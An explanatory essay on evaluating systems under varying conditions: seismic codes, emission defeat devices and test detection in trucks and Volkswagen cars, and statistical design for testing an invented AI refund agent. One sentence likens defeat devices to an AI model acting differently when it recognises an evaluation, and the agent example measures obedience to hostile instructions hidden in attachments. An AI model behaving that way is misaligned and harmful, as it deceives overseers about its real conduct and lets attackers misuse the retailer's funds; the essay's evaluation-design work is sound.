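R is the weakest part of the calculation. According to a later report in the same series, a committee chose the values by consensus, based on observed performance and general estimates, and they have little technical basis. The sideways force is also further from the cause of harm than SAR is. Once parts of a building begin to yield, damage depends mostly on how far they deform and how much energy they can absorb. The response is then no longer proportional to the shaking, so dividing by R can't give an exact limit.

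Measurements and theory had shown how the force should vary with a building's period, but engineers still learned from damaged buildings whether the overall level was high enough. Hamburger reports that American codes raised the coefficient for ordinary stiff structures from 10% to 13% and then to 18% after the earthquakes of 1971 and 1994, in which some buildings that met the code performed poorly.

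### The cost of greater detail

The 1959 provisions filled 7 small pages and had 5 definitions. By 2002, the earthquake section of the American design standard filled 111 larger pages and had 126 definitions. Villaverde and Portillo argue that such detail makes codes hard to follow and allows poorly trained engineers to rely on software they don't understand.

Greater detail can also make mapped values look more certain than they are. Since the late 1990s, American maps have used a separate calculation for every point on a 2-kilometre grid. Hamburger notes that the typical error in the mapped values can be 60% or more, and that the values have gone up and down between editions without becoming much more reliable.

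For simple, regular buildings, engineers still widely use the 1909 method, which represents the earthquake as a fixed sideways force, though they now choose the force from a spectrum. They have kept this simplification because the calculation is easy to check and has produced adequate designs for most buildings.

Villaverde and Portillo would go further and have codes state only the required safety and performance, leaving the method to the designer. The radio standard already allows a similar choice by accepting proof that exposure is within the inner limit. But even specialists find it difficult to predict how a building will respond. Fajfar describes a contest in which 41 teams predicted how a bridge column would move in six tests. They knew the ground motion and the column's dimensions and material properties, but the standard deviation of their predictions still averaged 39% of the mean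 for displacement and 48% for acceleration. An authority that accepted any recognised method could therefore receive very different answers for the same building.

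## How vehicle emission limits were extended beyond the test cycle

A vehicle engine may behave differently when it is being measured, because a computer controls it and can change its settings when the driving or the test changes. Regulators in the United States and Europe found that engines could meet a limit in the laboratory and emit several times as much on the road, so they extended the limits to ordinary driving.

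### Driving cycles and defeat devices

A driving cycle is a fixed sequence of speeds that a car follows on rollers in a laboratory. Laboratories test truck engines outside the truck in a similar way, using a sequence of engine speeds and torques (turning forces). The laboratory measures the mass of each pollutant and divides it by the distance for a car, or by the work done for a truck engine. American rules measure that work in horsepower-hours (hp·hr).

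The official American test for truck engines, the Federal Test Procedure, runs the sequence once from a cold start and once with a warm engine. The two runs have weights of 1/7 and 6/7. If m is the mass of the pollutant and W the work done, the result is

(m_cold / 7 + 6 m_warm / 7) / (W_cold / 7 + 6 W_warm / 7)

Suppose an engine emits 84 grams in the cold run and 70 grams in the warm run, and does 20 hp·hr of work in each. The cold run has a weight of 1/7 and the warm run 6/7, so the result is (12 + 60) / 20 = 3.6 grams per hp·hr. Any kind of driving that the test sequence leaves out has a weight of zero in this result.

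A defeat device is a part or software that makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers normally meet. The law allows exceptions, such as when the device protects the engine from damage. A device can count as a defeat device even if it doesn't detect a test. In 1995, General Motors paid $45 million to settle a case about 500,000 Cadillacs that emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on, because the standard test was run with it off.

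### The 1998 settlements

The largest early case concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and breathing problems. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), about 1.3 million heavy-duty diesel engines met the NOx limit in the 20-minute test but emitted up to three times as much on motorways. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered the problem in 1997, when it tested one company's engine. In October 1998, seven manufacturers with 95% of the American market for these engines agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle the case, including a civil penalty of $83.4 million.

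The test imitated stop-and-go city driving, as Heavy Duty Trucking explains, but the extra emissions came from a fuel-saving mode used at motorway speeds. The Federal Register's *Notice of Filing of Consent Decree Under the Clean Air Act* (1998) describes software that changed fuel injection timing in actual use.

A truck's average emissions depend on where it drives. If it does 80% of its work on motorways, where it emits three times the limit, and emits exactly the limit the rest of the time, its average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 times the limit.

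EPA and the engine makers disagreed about what the software was for. In Transport Topics' *EPA Fines Engine Makers*, the head of EPA claims that the companies had programmed the engines to recognise a test. The companies denied breaking the law and, according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, complained that the agency had known about the test problem. The two sides settled, so no court ruled on the dispute.

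### The not-to-exceed zone

The settlements added a laboratory test at steady speeds and the first "not-to-exceed" limits, which EPA later extended to other engines. A not-to-exceed limit applies to any driving within a certain region of engine speed and load. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Not-To-Exceed test procedures* (2014) defines the main part of this zone by three conditions:

- The engine speed is above n_lo + 0.15 × (n_hi − n_lo), where n_lo and n_hi are a low and a high reference speed taken from the engine's power curve.
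- The torque is at least 30% of the engine's maximum.
- The power is at least 30% of the engine's maximum.

A hypothetical engine has reference speeds of 1,000 and 2,000 revolutions per minute, a maximum torque of 1,800 newton-metres and a maximum power of 300 kilowatts. The zone starts at 1,150 revolutions per minute. At that speed, 30% of the maximum torque (540 newton-metres) produces only 65 kilowatts, less than the 90 kilowatts the third condition requires. So the engine has to deliver about 750 newton-metres at that speed before the limit applies.

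Emissions in the zone must stay below the limit when averaged over any period of 30 seconds or more. If a truck in heavy traffic leaves the zone every 20 seconds, it therefore produces no valid measurements. The limit also doesn't apply while the engine is starting, when the exhaust leaving the catalyst is below 250 °C, or, for many engines, when the intake air or coolant is cold. A manufacturer could ask EPA to restrict testing in a region of the zone that accounts for less than 5% of the engine's use.

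The zone made it possible to test trucks at work. In one programme, manufacturers test engine types that EPA chooses, using portable instruments on board while a regular driver does a normal day's work. But DieselNet's *NTE (Not-To-Exceed) Testing* reports that less than 10% of a typical dataset from such tests consists of valid measurements.

### From one zone to two bins

EPA's 2023 rule replaces the not-to-exceed zone with moving windows for trucks from model year 2027. The eCFR's *Test procedures for off-cycle testing* requires measurement to begin before the engine starts, with the coolant at 40 °C or below, so cold starts now count. It divides the day's data into overlapping 300-second windows that start about one second apart.

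The evaluator sorts the windows by load, which is the carbon dioxide emitted in each window as a percentage of roughly what the engine would emit at full power. In the regulation's example, an engine of 406.5 horsepower emits 428.2 grams of carbon dioxide per hp·hr. At full power it would emit 428.2 × 406.5 × 300 / 3,600 = 14,505 grams in 300 seconds. It emits 3,948 grams in the window, or 27% of that amount, so the window goes into bin 2.

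The NOx limits in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Overview of exhaust emission standards* become more lenient as the day's mean temperature falls below 25 °C.

| Bin | Load | Limit at 25 °C or above | Limit at 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% or less | 10.0 grams per hour | 15.0 grams per hour |
| 2 | Above 6% | 58 milligrams per hp·hr | 102 milligrams per hp·hr |

The first limit is per hour because an idling engine does almost no useful work, so dividing its emissions by work would give a huge and unstable result. With separate limits, low emissions on the motorway can't offset high emissions at idle. But the result within each bin is an average over all windows, so an engine can still pass despite a short period of very high emissions. The old limit applied to every valid 30-second measurement, although it covered much less of the day's operation.

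#### The 2026 proposal

In July 2026, before the new limits took effect, EPA proposed to weaken other parts of the programme. Truck News' *Industry reaction mixed to EPA’s updated NOx proposal* reports that the laboratory limit of 35 milligrams per hp·hr would stay. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) would keep the shorter warranties of model year 2026 and postpone longer "useful life" requirements until model year 2030. The 2023 rule had extended useful life, the distance over which the limits apply, from 435,000 to 650,000 miles for the heaviest engines. Manufacturers could also pay a penalty to sell certain engines that miss the standard.

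The most disputed change concerns diesel exhaust fluid, which a truck sprays into its exhaust so that a catalyst can break down NOx. Current software restricts the truck's speed or power if the fluid runs out or the system fails. EPA wants to remove these restrictions from new vehicles because faulty sensors have stopped trucks and farm machines. It estimates that the proposal would retain almost 90% of the NOx reductions from the 2023 rule.

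Eight environmental groups dispute this in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They calculate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total NOx emissions from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could be up to 38% higher. A 38% increase is equivalent to each of those vehicles emitting about 20 times as much NOx as one that uses the fluid (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38). The groups assumed the 2% figure, so their calculation shows how sensitive the total is to a few trucks but doesn't predict how many drivers would stop using the fluid.

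The windows procedure was in the federal regulations in August 2026. NTEA's *Amendments and nonconformance penalties for MY 2027 and later heavy-duty highway engines* (2026) says that EPA's proposal also amends test procedures, so details could still change. *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026) reports that fleets were still waiting for the final rule as of 16 November.

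### The Volkswagen measurements

Europe had far more diesel cars than the United States. Reports of high emissions on European roads led the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, to commission measurements in America. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), at West Virginia University, tested three diesel cars with portable instruments on Californian routes covering city, motorway and hill driving. All three cars had approval under the same American standard, which limited NOx to 0.043 grams per kilometre.

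| Car | NOx control | Road emissions as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap that stores NOx | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | Catalyst with exhaust fluid | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | Catalyst with exhaust fluid | Generally 1 or less |

The Jetta emitted roughly 0.6 to 1.5 grams per kilometre. The BMW's results show that a diesel car could meet the limit on most of the same roads. One of the cars covered nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, mostly on motorways. California's regulator tested two of the three cars in its laboratory.

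Thiruvengadam (2019) reports in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that the project's award was only about $69,000 and that luck played a major role. Neither the manufacturers' routine checks of cars in use nor EPA's own surveillance had revealed the problem.

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using software that recognised the official test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. Volkswagen admitted using the software, which ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced their effect at other times.

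Cars from more than one company had high emissions on the road. ICCT's *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (2014) found that cars approved under Euro 6, then the newest European standard, averaged 7 times their NOx limit on the road. A few emitted much less than the rest, so the technology for clean diesel cars already existed.

### Real-driving emissions tests

The European Union added a road test to the laboratory test, with binding NOx limits for new types of car from September 2017. Portable instruments measure the exhaust during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads. The distance is split about equally between urban, rural and motorway driving. The car must meet the limit over the whole trip and also over the urban part alone.

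The original rules set these ranges for temperature and altitude:

| Condition | Moderate range | Extended range |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 30 °C | −7 to 0 °C and 30 to 35 °C |
| Altitude | Up to 700 metres | 700 to 1,300 metres |

In the extended range, the evaluator divides the measured emissions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit. A trip outside both ranges doesn't count. A calculation based on speed multiplied by acceleration also rules out trips with very aggressive driving, and another rules out trips with unusually gentle driving.

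The conformity factor is the number by which the laboratory limit is multiplied to get the road limit. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, it has changed as follows:

| Start for new types of car | Conformity factor | Road limit (milligrams per kilometre) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

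The first factor gave manufacturers time to adapt. The later ones allow only for the uncertainty of portable instruments, and the European Commission lowered them as the instruments improved. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court because they allowed cars to exceed the limit set by the legislature. The cities won in 2018, but the EU's highest court overturned the decision in 2022, ruling that the cities had no right to bring the case. Under the regulation adopted in 2024, the next standard, Euro 7, keeps the limit of 80 milligrams and applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026.

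### Poor coverage and test detection

Vehicle emissions can differ between the laboratory and the road for two reasons. One is poor coverage, where the test gives too little weight to conditions that are common on the road. The other is test detection, where the vehicle behaves differently in the test than it would in the same conditions elsewhere, as an AI model may if it recognises an evaluation.

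A test cycle can miss high emissions even when the manufacturer has no intent to cheat. A catalyst that works well in hot exhaust may hardly work after an hour of slow city deliveries, so an engine can pass a cycle with little slow driving and still have high emissions in the city. A manufacturer can also exploit such a gap deliberately, without software that detects the test. Makers of the 1998 truck engines could have done this by having the engine switch modes whenever the truck reached a steady motorway speed. However, an EPA official quoted in Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA* described software that also sensed timing and temperature, which is closer to detecting the test.

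Testing under more laboratory conditions can correct poor coverage, but a vehicle that can detect laboratory testing could still pass. A road test addresses both problems because the vehicle drives in ordinary traffic and the exact sequence of speeds isn't known in advance.

Researchers can repeat a road trip in the laboratory to find out which fault is present. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) describes a study in which a vehicle followed a close simulation of its road route on rollers. If emissions are high both on the road and on the rollers, the official cycle leaves out something about the driving. If they are high only on the road, the vehicle may have detected the laboratory test, but differences in temperature or wind could also explain the result.

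The size of the gap alone is weaker evidence. Carder, a West Virginia researcher, said he wouldn't be surprised if emissions averaged over a trip were 3 to 4 times as high on the road as in the laboratory. ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx* treats emissions above three or four times the limit in most tests as a sign that a prohibited defeat device is almost certainly present. The first comparison is with laboratory emissions, which can be well below the limit, and the second is with the limit itself. Even so, the two statements show how hard it is to infer intent from a multiple of 4. The Jetta's multiple of 15 to 35 is far higher than either figure.

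### Emissions outside the boundaries

A wider test might only move the point at which emissions rise if manufacturers design engines just for the tested conditions. Experience with the American not-to-exceed zone partly supports this. DieselNet reports that driving at low load, which the zone excludes, could account for more than half of a truck's NOx over a working day. Emissions were also high when the exhaust was below 250 °C, where the limit didn't apply.

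But these emissions don't show that manufacturers deliberately shifted pollution into the excluded periods. Catalysts work poorly in cool exhaust, so the regulation excluded periods when the exhaust was cool. The exclusion did remove one reason for manufacturers to keep the catalyst warm, which they could do by changing how the engine idles, for example. A sudden rise in emissions just outside a boundary with no physical significance, such as an altitude of 5,500 feet, would be better evidence that manufacturers were exploiting the limits of the regulation.

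The zone also covered the driving at issue in 1998. DieselNet considers it suitable for ensuring that engines meet the standard at motorway cruising speeds. Its benefit could therefore be large for a truck that crosses the country but small for one that delivers parcels in a city. The wider test still left some driving uncovered, but it brought a major source of emissions under control.

The new windows bring low-load driving under a limit but leave other gaps. They exclude data recorded below 5 °C, above 5,500 feet or in very hot weather, so a truck in a cold region may produce little usable data for much of the winter. The ban on defeat devices still applies in those conditions, but enforcing it requires emissions measurements beyond the routine test.

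## How to design and report a condition-dependent evaluation

Nobody can test a system in every condition, so the design of an evaluation determines which differences it can reveal. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. State the decision and the intended use.
2. List the conditions that could affect performance.
3. Screen them with a small test.
4. Choose levels for the conditions that remain.
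5. Cross the conditions that are likely to interact.
6. Hold back some combinations to check predictions.
7. Report the results together with the choices behind them.

### From a decision to a list of conditions

In an invented example, an Irish online retailer that also sells in Poland wants an AI agent to answer refund requests. The agent reads the customer's email, looks up the orders, and pays or refuses the refund. The retailer has to decide which kinds of requests the agent may settle without an employee's approval. It requires a success rate of at least 90% for each of these kinds. It also wants the agent to obey hostile instructions hidden in an attachment less than 1% of the time.

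*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), guidance from the International Network's ten governments, also starts with the purpose of the evaluation. It advises evaluators to match the conditions of use as far as practical, but does not cover tests of agents or the interpretation of results. In August 2026, NIST announced TEVV-Athlon, a broader framework for evaluations that depend on the application, including those of agents.

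The decision also determines the measure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%. The retailer can't take back a refund and try again, so it uses success on the first attempt. It also counts wrongful refunds, which cost it money, separately from wrongful refusals, which harm customers.

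The retailer's staff know which requests are difficult, and its complaint records show where people made mistakes. From these it lists eight conditions:

- the number of orders in the request
- the customer's language
- scanned attachments
- a long email history
- an angry tone
- discontinued products
- a slow order system
- a low reasoning effort setting

Hostile instructions get a separate test because even rare failures could be expensive.

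### Screening, levels and combinations

Eight conditions with two settings each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The retailer screens the conditions by testing 16 of these combinations with 20 tasks each. It chooses the 16 so that each condition has its harder setting in half of them, which lets every run contribute to the estimate for every condition. At a 90% success rate, each estimated effect has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. If the retailer changed one condition at a time, the same 320 runs would form nine groups of about 35, and the standard error would be about 7 points.

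This method is called a fractional factorial design. It can't separate all interactions between conditions, and with 320 runs it can easily miss an effect of 5 points. A screening test therefore can't prove that a condition is harmless. In the example, only language and the number of orders have large effects.

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle the remaining conditions: let them occur as often as they do in use, hold them constant, or test a range of values. The retailer mixes tones and attachments in the same proportions as its real email. It fixes the model version, harness and reasoning effort because its contract specifies them. Holding a condition constant can hide problems that occur at other values. For example, a face detection test with only good lighting would not show that poor lighting affects detection more for people with darker skin.

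The retailer tests requests involving 1, 2, 4 and 8 orders, a range that covers nearly all requests. Testing only two levels would not show whether performance falls steadily or drops suddenly. The retailer tests each number of orders in both languages, giving eight combinations, because errors in a weaker language may accumulate over a longer task.

Crossing only the conditions that are likely to interact reduces the number of runs. With 300 tasks per combination, the main test takes 2,400 runs, while testing all 256 combinations from the screening stage would take 76,800.

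### The number of trials

For n independent trials with success rate p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a system succeeds in 90% of 1,000 trials, its success rate has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. Dividing those trials equally among ten conditions raises the standard error to 3 points for each condition. Even if the system were equally good in all ten, chance alone would bring the lowest score down to about 85% on average. Detecting a real difference between 90% and 85% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 680 trials per condition.

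These figures assume a different task for each trial. Repeating tasks is less useful if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about other tasks of the same kind. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average for M tasks with N runs each as

(τ² + W / N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance of a single run on the same task. Suppose that τ² is 0.06 and W is 0.03.

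| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 |

Agents' performance often varies widely between tasks. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) tested four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, an agent benchmark. On most tasks, the models either succeeded every time or failed every time. Even so, repeating tasks would be useful if the evaluator cared only about those 165 tasks, or about how consistent an agent is.

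#### Tests without a failure

If a system has a failure rate of p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. This bound is approximately 3 / n, or 1.0% for 300 trials. The retailer therefore needs 300 tests with hostile instructions and no failures to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%.

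If the 300 tests were divided equally among ten kinds of attack, each kind would get 30, and no failures in 30 tests would support only the claim that the failure rate for that kind is below 9.5%. To be 95% confident that all ten rates were below 1%, the retailer would need about 530 tests per kind, or 5,300 in total.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the retailer writes ten attacks and makes 30 small variations of each. If all the variations of an attack have the same result, the test contains only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

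The screening, the main test, the attack test and a later check of 300 runs add up to 3,320 runs, which would cost €6,640 at €2 each. But Luettgau and colleagues point out that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars, and at €200 per run the total would be €664,000. An evaluator with a smaller budget should test fewer conditions rather than run too few trials in each for the results to affect the decision.

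### Results and held-back combinations

The retailer holds back the results for Polish requests with 4 and 8 orders. It fits a model to the other six combinations, assuming that Polish reduces the odds of success by the same factor whatever the number of orders. The model predicts success rates of 87% and 76% for the two held-back combinations, but the measured rates are 80% and 60%. The retailer concludes that language and the number of orders interact.

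It then fits a separate curve for each language, using all the data, including the results it had held back. Those results can no longer test the curves, so it runs 300 more Polish requests with 6 orders each. The Polish curve predicts 69% success and the agent succeeds on 71%, a difference well within sampling error.

The table shows the results of the main test. The figures in brackets are lower bounds with 95% confidence for each combination taken separately.

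| Number of orders | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% (96%) | 97% (95%) |
| 2 | 96% (94%) | 92% (89%) |
| 4 | 92% (89%) | 80% (76%) |
| 8 | 85% (81%) | 60% (55%) |

Three combinations clearly meet the 90% requirement, and three fail it. English requests with 4 orders and Polish requests with 2 are uncertain, because their measured rates are above 90% but their lower bounds are below it. If each rate stayed at 92%, the retailer would need about 600 tasks per combination instead of 300 to raise the lower bounds above 90%.

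### Partial pooling

Suppose the retailer adds ten smaller languages and can run only 30 tasks in each. It could treat each language separately, which would give very noisy results, or combine all ten, which would hide the differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that can be done with a hierarchical model. The model assumes that the ten languages' success rates come from a common distribution and estimates how much they vary. It then moves each result towards the overall average, and noisy results move the most.

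In a simple version, the estimate for one language is

B × (its own result) + (1 − B) × (overall average)

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is now the standard deviation of the true rates between languages and σ is the standard error of the language's own result. Suppose the overall average is 90% and τ is 3 points. A language with 80% success on 30 tasks has a σ of about 7.3 points, so B is 0.14 and the estimate is 88.6%. With 300 tasks, σ is 2.3 points, B is 0.63 and the estimate is 83.7%.

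HiBayES, the framework from AISI, applies this idea to the logarithm of the odds of success. Luettgau and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rate was 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning. Weighting every question equally gives an overall average of about 78%, which is closer to the reasoning rate because there were more reasoning questions. The overall estimate from HiBayES was halfway between the two domains. This removes the effect of the number of questions, but weighting the domains equally may not match actual use any better.

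A Bayesian model also needs a prior, which states what values are plausible before the evaluator sees the data. Luettgau and colleagues argue that readers can criticize a stated prior, unlike a hidden assumption. Their own prior in the coding and reasoning example assumes differences between domains of around 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Thousands of questions easily outweighed this prior, but with 20 questions per domain it could have hidden much of a real difference. An evaluator with little data should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider prior and also publish the unpooled results, especially for safety tests.

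Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies within the wider one. That rule is unreliable because a very small test produces an interval wide enough to contain almost anything. A safer method is to decide beforehand how large a difference matters, then check whether the interval for the difference excludes anything larger.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and implements its models in HiBayES. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a method that resamples whole groups of results. Stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate, since a strong prior can also make them stable. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*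 reports narrower uncertainty intervals from related models, but notes that these models depend on more assumptions. For evaluators who don't want to choose a prior, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a package for small tests that uses conventional confidence intervals.

### Fitted curves

Numbers of orders, unlike languages, have a natural sequence, so the retailer can also share information between them by fitting a curve for each language. The English curve uses all 1,200 English results to estimate two numbers, a starting level and a slope. For English requests with 4 orders, this reduces the standard error from 1.6 to 0.9 points and raises the lower bound from 89% to just over 90%. The lower bound for Polish requests with 2 orders also rises to just over 90%, so the retailer can settle both uncertain cases without further tests.

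That conclusion depends on the curves having the right shape. The check at 6 orders supports the Polish curve, but the English curve had no such check. Luettgau and colleagues used a similar method for reasoning effort and assumed that each increase in effort changes the log-odds by the same amount. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness would violate that assumption, since the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

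A fitted curve is better than separate cells if the condition has an order, performance changes smoothly and the curve predicts results left out of the fit. If performance may jump, for example when an input exceeds a model's maximum length, separate cells are better.

### Choosing a summary

To summarise the results, the retailer needs to know how common each kind of request is and how much mistakes cost. It matches each request to the nearest number of orders tested and assumes each mistake costs €20 per order.

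| Language and number of orders | Share of requests | Failure rate | Expected loss per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 1 | 50% | 2% | €200 |
| English, 2 | 20% | 4% | €320 |
| English, 4 | 8% | 8% | €512 |
| English, 8 | 2% | 15% | €480 |
| Polish, 1 | 12% | 3% | €72 |
| Polish, 2 | 5% | 8% | €160 |
| Polish, 4 | 2% | 20% | €320 |
| Polish, 8 | 1% | 40% | €640 |

The average with these use weights is 95.7%, while the plain average of the eight combinations is 87.5%. The weighted average is the right one for predicting how many mistakes the agent would make if it handled every request. But it would also pass a 90% threshold, even though the agent fails 40% of the largest Polish requests.

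If the weights are uncertain, the evaluator can vary them. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this for a ranking of AI agents based on a weighted score. With 1,000 sets of weights drawn around the original ones, the median Kendall's τ was 0.80, so about nine in ten pairs of agents kept their order. When the weights varied much more widely, the median fell to 0.52, so about three in four pairs did.

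Reporting the worst condition's score, 60%, protects people whose requests are rare. But the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance, and it tends to fall as the evaluator divides the data into more conditions. If a system has a 90% chance of success on every test and is tested 10 times in each of 100 conditions, there is a 72% chance that at least one condition scores 60% or less. The worst score is a sensible summary only if the evaluator fixes a small number of conditions in advance and tests each one thoroughly.

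Expected harm is the frequency of a condition times its failure rate times the severity of a failure. Here it totals €2,704 per 1,000 requests. Polish requests with 8 orders make up 1% of all requests but 24% of the loss, so they are an obvious choice for human review. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar idea to cyberattacks, combining benchmark results with estimates from human experts and language models to calculate how much AI increases expected harm. For rare and catastrophic failures, there are few observations of frequency or severity, so the result may depend mostly on judgement. The total also doesn't show who bears the loss.

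The last option is a limit that varies with the condition, as in the blasting curve. The agent's success rate falls to 90% at about 5 orders in English and between 2 and 3 in Polish. If the retailer uses the lower bounds instead of the best estimates, the limits are 4 and 2. A varying limit suits the retailer best because it can send requests above the limit to an employee.

#### One number for buyers and regulators

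Condition-dependent results can still be reduced to a single score or verdict when someone needs one. A buyer comparing twenty products can't study a response curve for each, but can ask every supplier for an average across conditions that uses the buyer's own weights. A regulator who needs a yes or a no can require a system to pass in every condition on a fixed list, so that good results in one condition can't offset bad results in another.

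#### When to stop dividing

An evaluator could keep dividing Polish requests by region, product and the customer's age until every group contained a single request. A further division is useful only if it could change the decision and someone can recognise the group in practice. In the example, English requests with 1 order would be worth splitting by product if the agent failed more than 10% of the time on some product, but not if the failure rates ranged from 1% to 3%.

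#### Choosing breakdowns after seeing the results

An evaluator who compares 20 subgroups at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference, if there are no real differences and the comparisons are independent. A developer could also publish only the breakdowns in which its system does well. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible differences, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated in advance. They regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. The retailer in the example found the interaction between language and size by exploring the data, so it needed the new test at 6 orders to confirm the curve.

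### Operating envelopes

Developers of automated vehicles state in advance where and when a vehicle can drive itself. SAE International, an engineers' organisation, calls these conditions the operational design domain in its standard J3016. They can include road type, speed, weather and time of day. United Nations Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping originally allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour. Outside the permitted conditions, the system must prompt the driver to take over.

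The retailer's operating envelope could be requests with up to 4 orders in English or up to 2 in Polish, for one version of the model and harness. This covers about 95% of its requests. The order limit depends on the language, so stating that the agent works for up to 4 orders in either language would wrongly include Polish requests with 3 or 4 orders.

An envelope is useful only if someone can tell whether a case is inside it. Before the agent starts, a simple program can count the orders, identify the language, and pass requests outside the envelope to an employee. It can't reliably identify hidden hostile instructions, so the retailer can't exclude them from the envelope and has to show that the agent resists them.

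The envelope should also distinguish conditions in which the agent failed from those the retailer never tested. Requests in German and Polish requests with 8 orders are both outside the envelope, but the retailer tested only the Polish ones, and the agent did badly on them. Finally, the agent may perform differently in use than in the test. Employees can measure this by rechecking a random sample of the refunds it has settled.

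### The search for an inner quantity

Radio engineers could use one inner limit at all relevant frequencies because SAR, the power absorbed per kilogram, accounts for how absorption varies. An equivalent for AI would be a quantity that predicts failure in the same way regardless of a task's language, length or subject. Evaluators could then set one limit on that quantity and calculate which tasks the system may handle.

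A model's uncertainty about its own answer is one candidate. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a 2025 result that uses variation in a model's hidden states (the numbers it calculates internally) to derive an upper bound on its uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. This measurement has not yet been linked to harm. A model can be certain and wrong, or certain that an action will work when nobody has authorised it.

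A single measure of uncertainty may not be enough for agents. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agent uncertainty is "not a single scalar quantity", because different sources of uncertainty require different responses. An agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request, search again after a poor search result and perhaps choose another tool if one is unreliable.

The retailer could test a candidate measure by plotting the failure rate against it separately for English and Polish requests. If the two curves matched, one limit would work for both languages. If the agent failed 2% of the English requests and 9% of the Polish ones at the same level of stated confidence, the retailer would still need separate limits. General capability, the main dimension behind many benchmark scores, doesn't solve the problem because it describes the model and so has the same value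 for every request.

### Reporting the choices

Readers need to know how an evaluator produced a breakdown of results to interpret it. Barocas and colleagues list eleven choices that affect a disaggregated evaluation and recommend documenting the reasons for them. They wrote about groups of people, but the list also applies to other conditions.

| Choice | Refund evaluation |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find which requests the agent settles correctly at least 90% of the time |
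| Evaluator | The retailer |
| Time | Before use, and again after a change of model or harness |
| System | The whole agent, including its access to the order system |
| Place | A copy of the retailer's software |
| Conditions of interest | Language and number of orders |
| Other conditions | Model, harness and reasoning effort fixed; the rest mixed as in use |
| Data | Tasks based on past requests, without customers' personal details |
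| Measure | Success on the first attempt |
| Analysis | Lower bounds, one curve per language and a check at 6 orders |
| Transparency | Full results for the agent's supplier, a summary for the public |

The model card is the earliest widely known format for such information. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card states a model's intended use and the factors that may affect its performance, and gives results for separate groups and combinations of groups.

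Filling in forms takes time, and evaluators have often not done it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a format that a program fills in from existing sources. Each score has a path with five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule. The path shows, for example, that GPT-5's score of 99.4% on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500.

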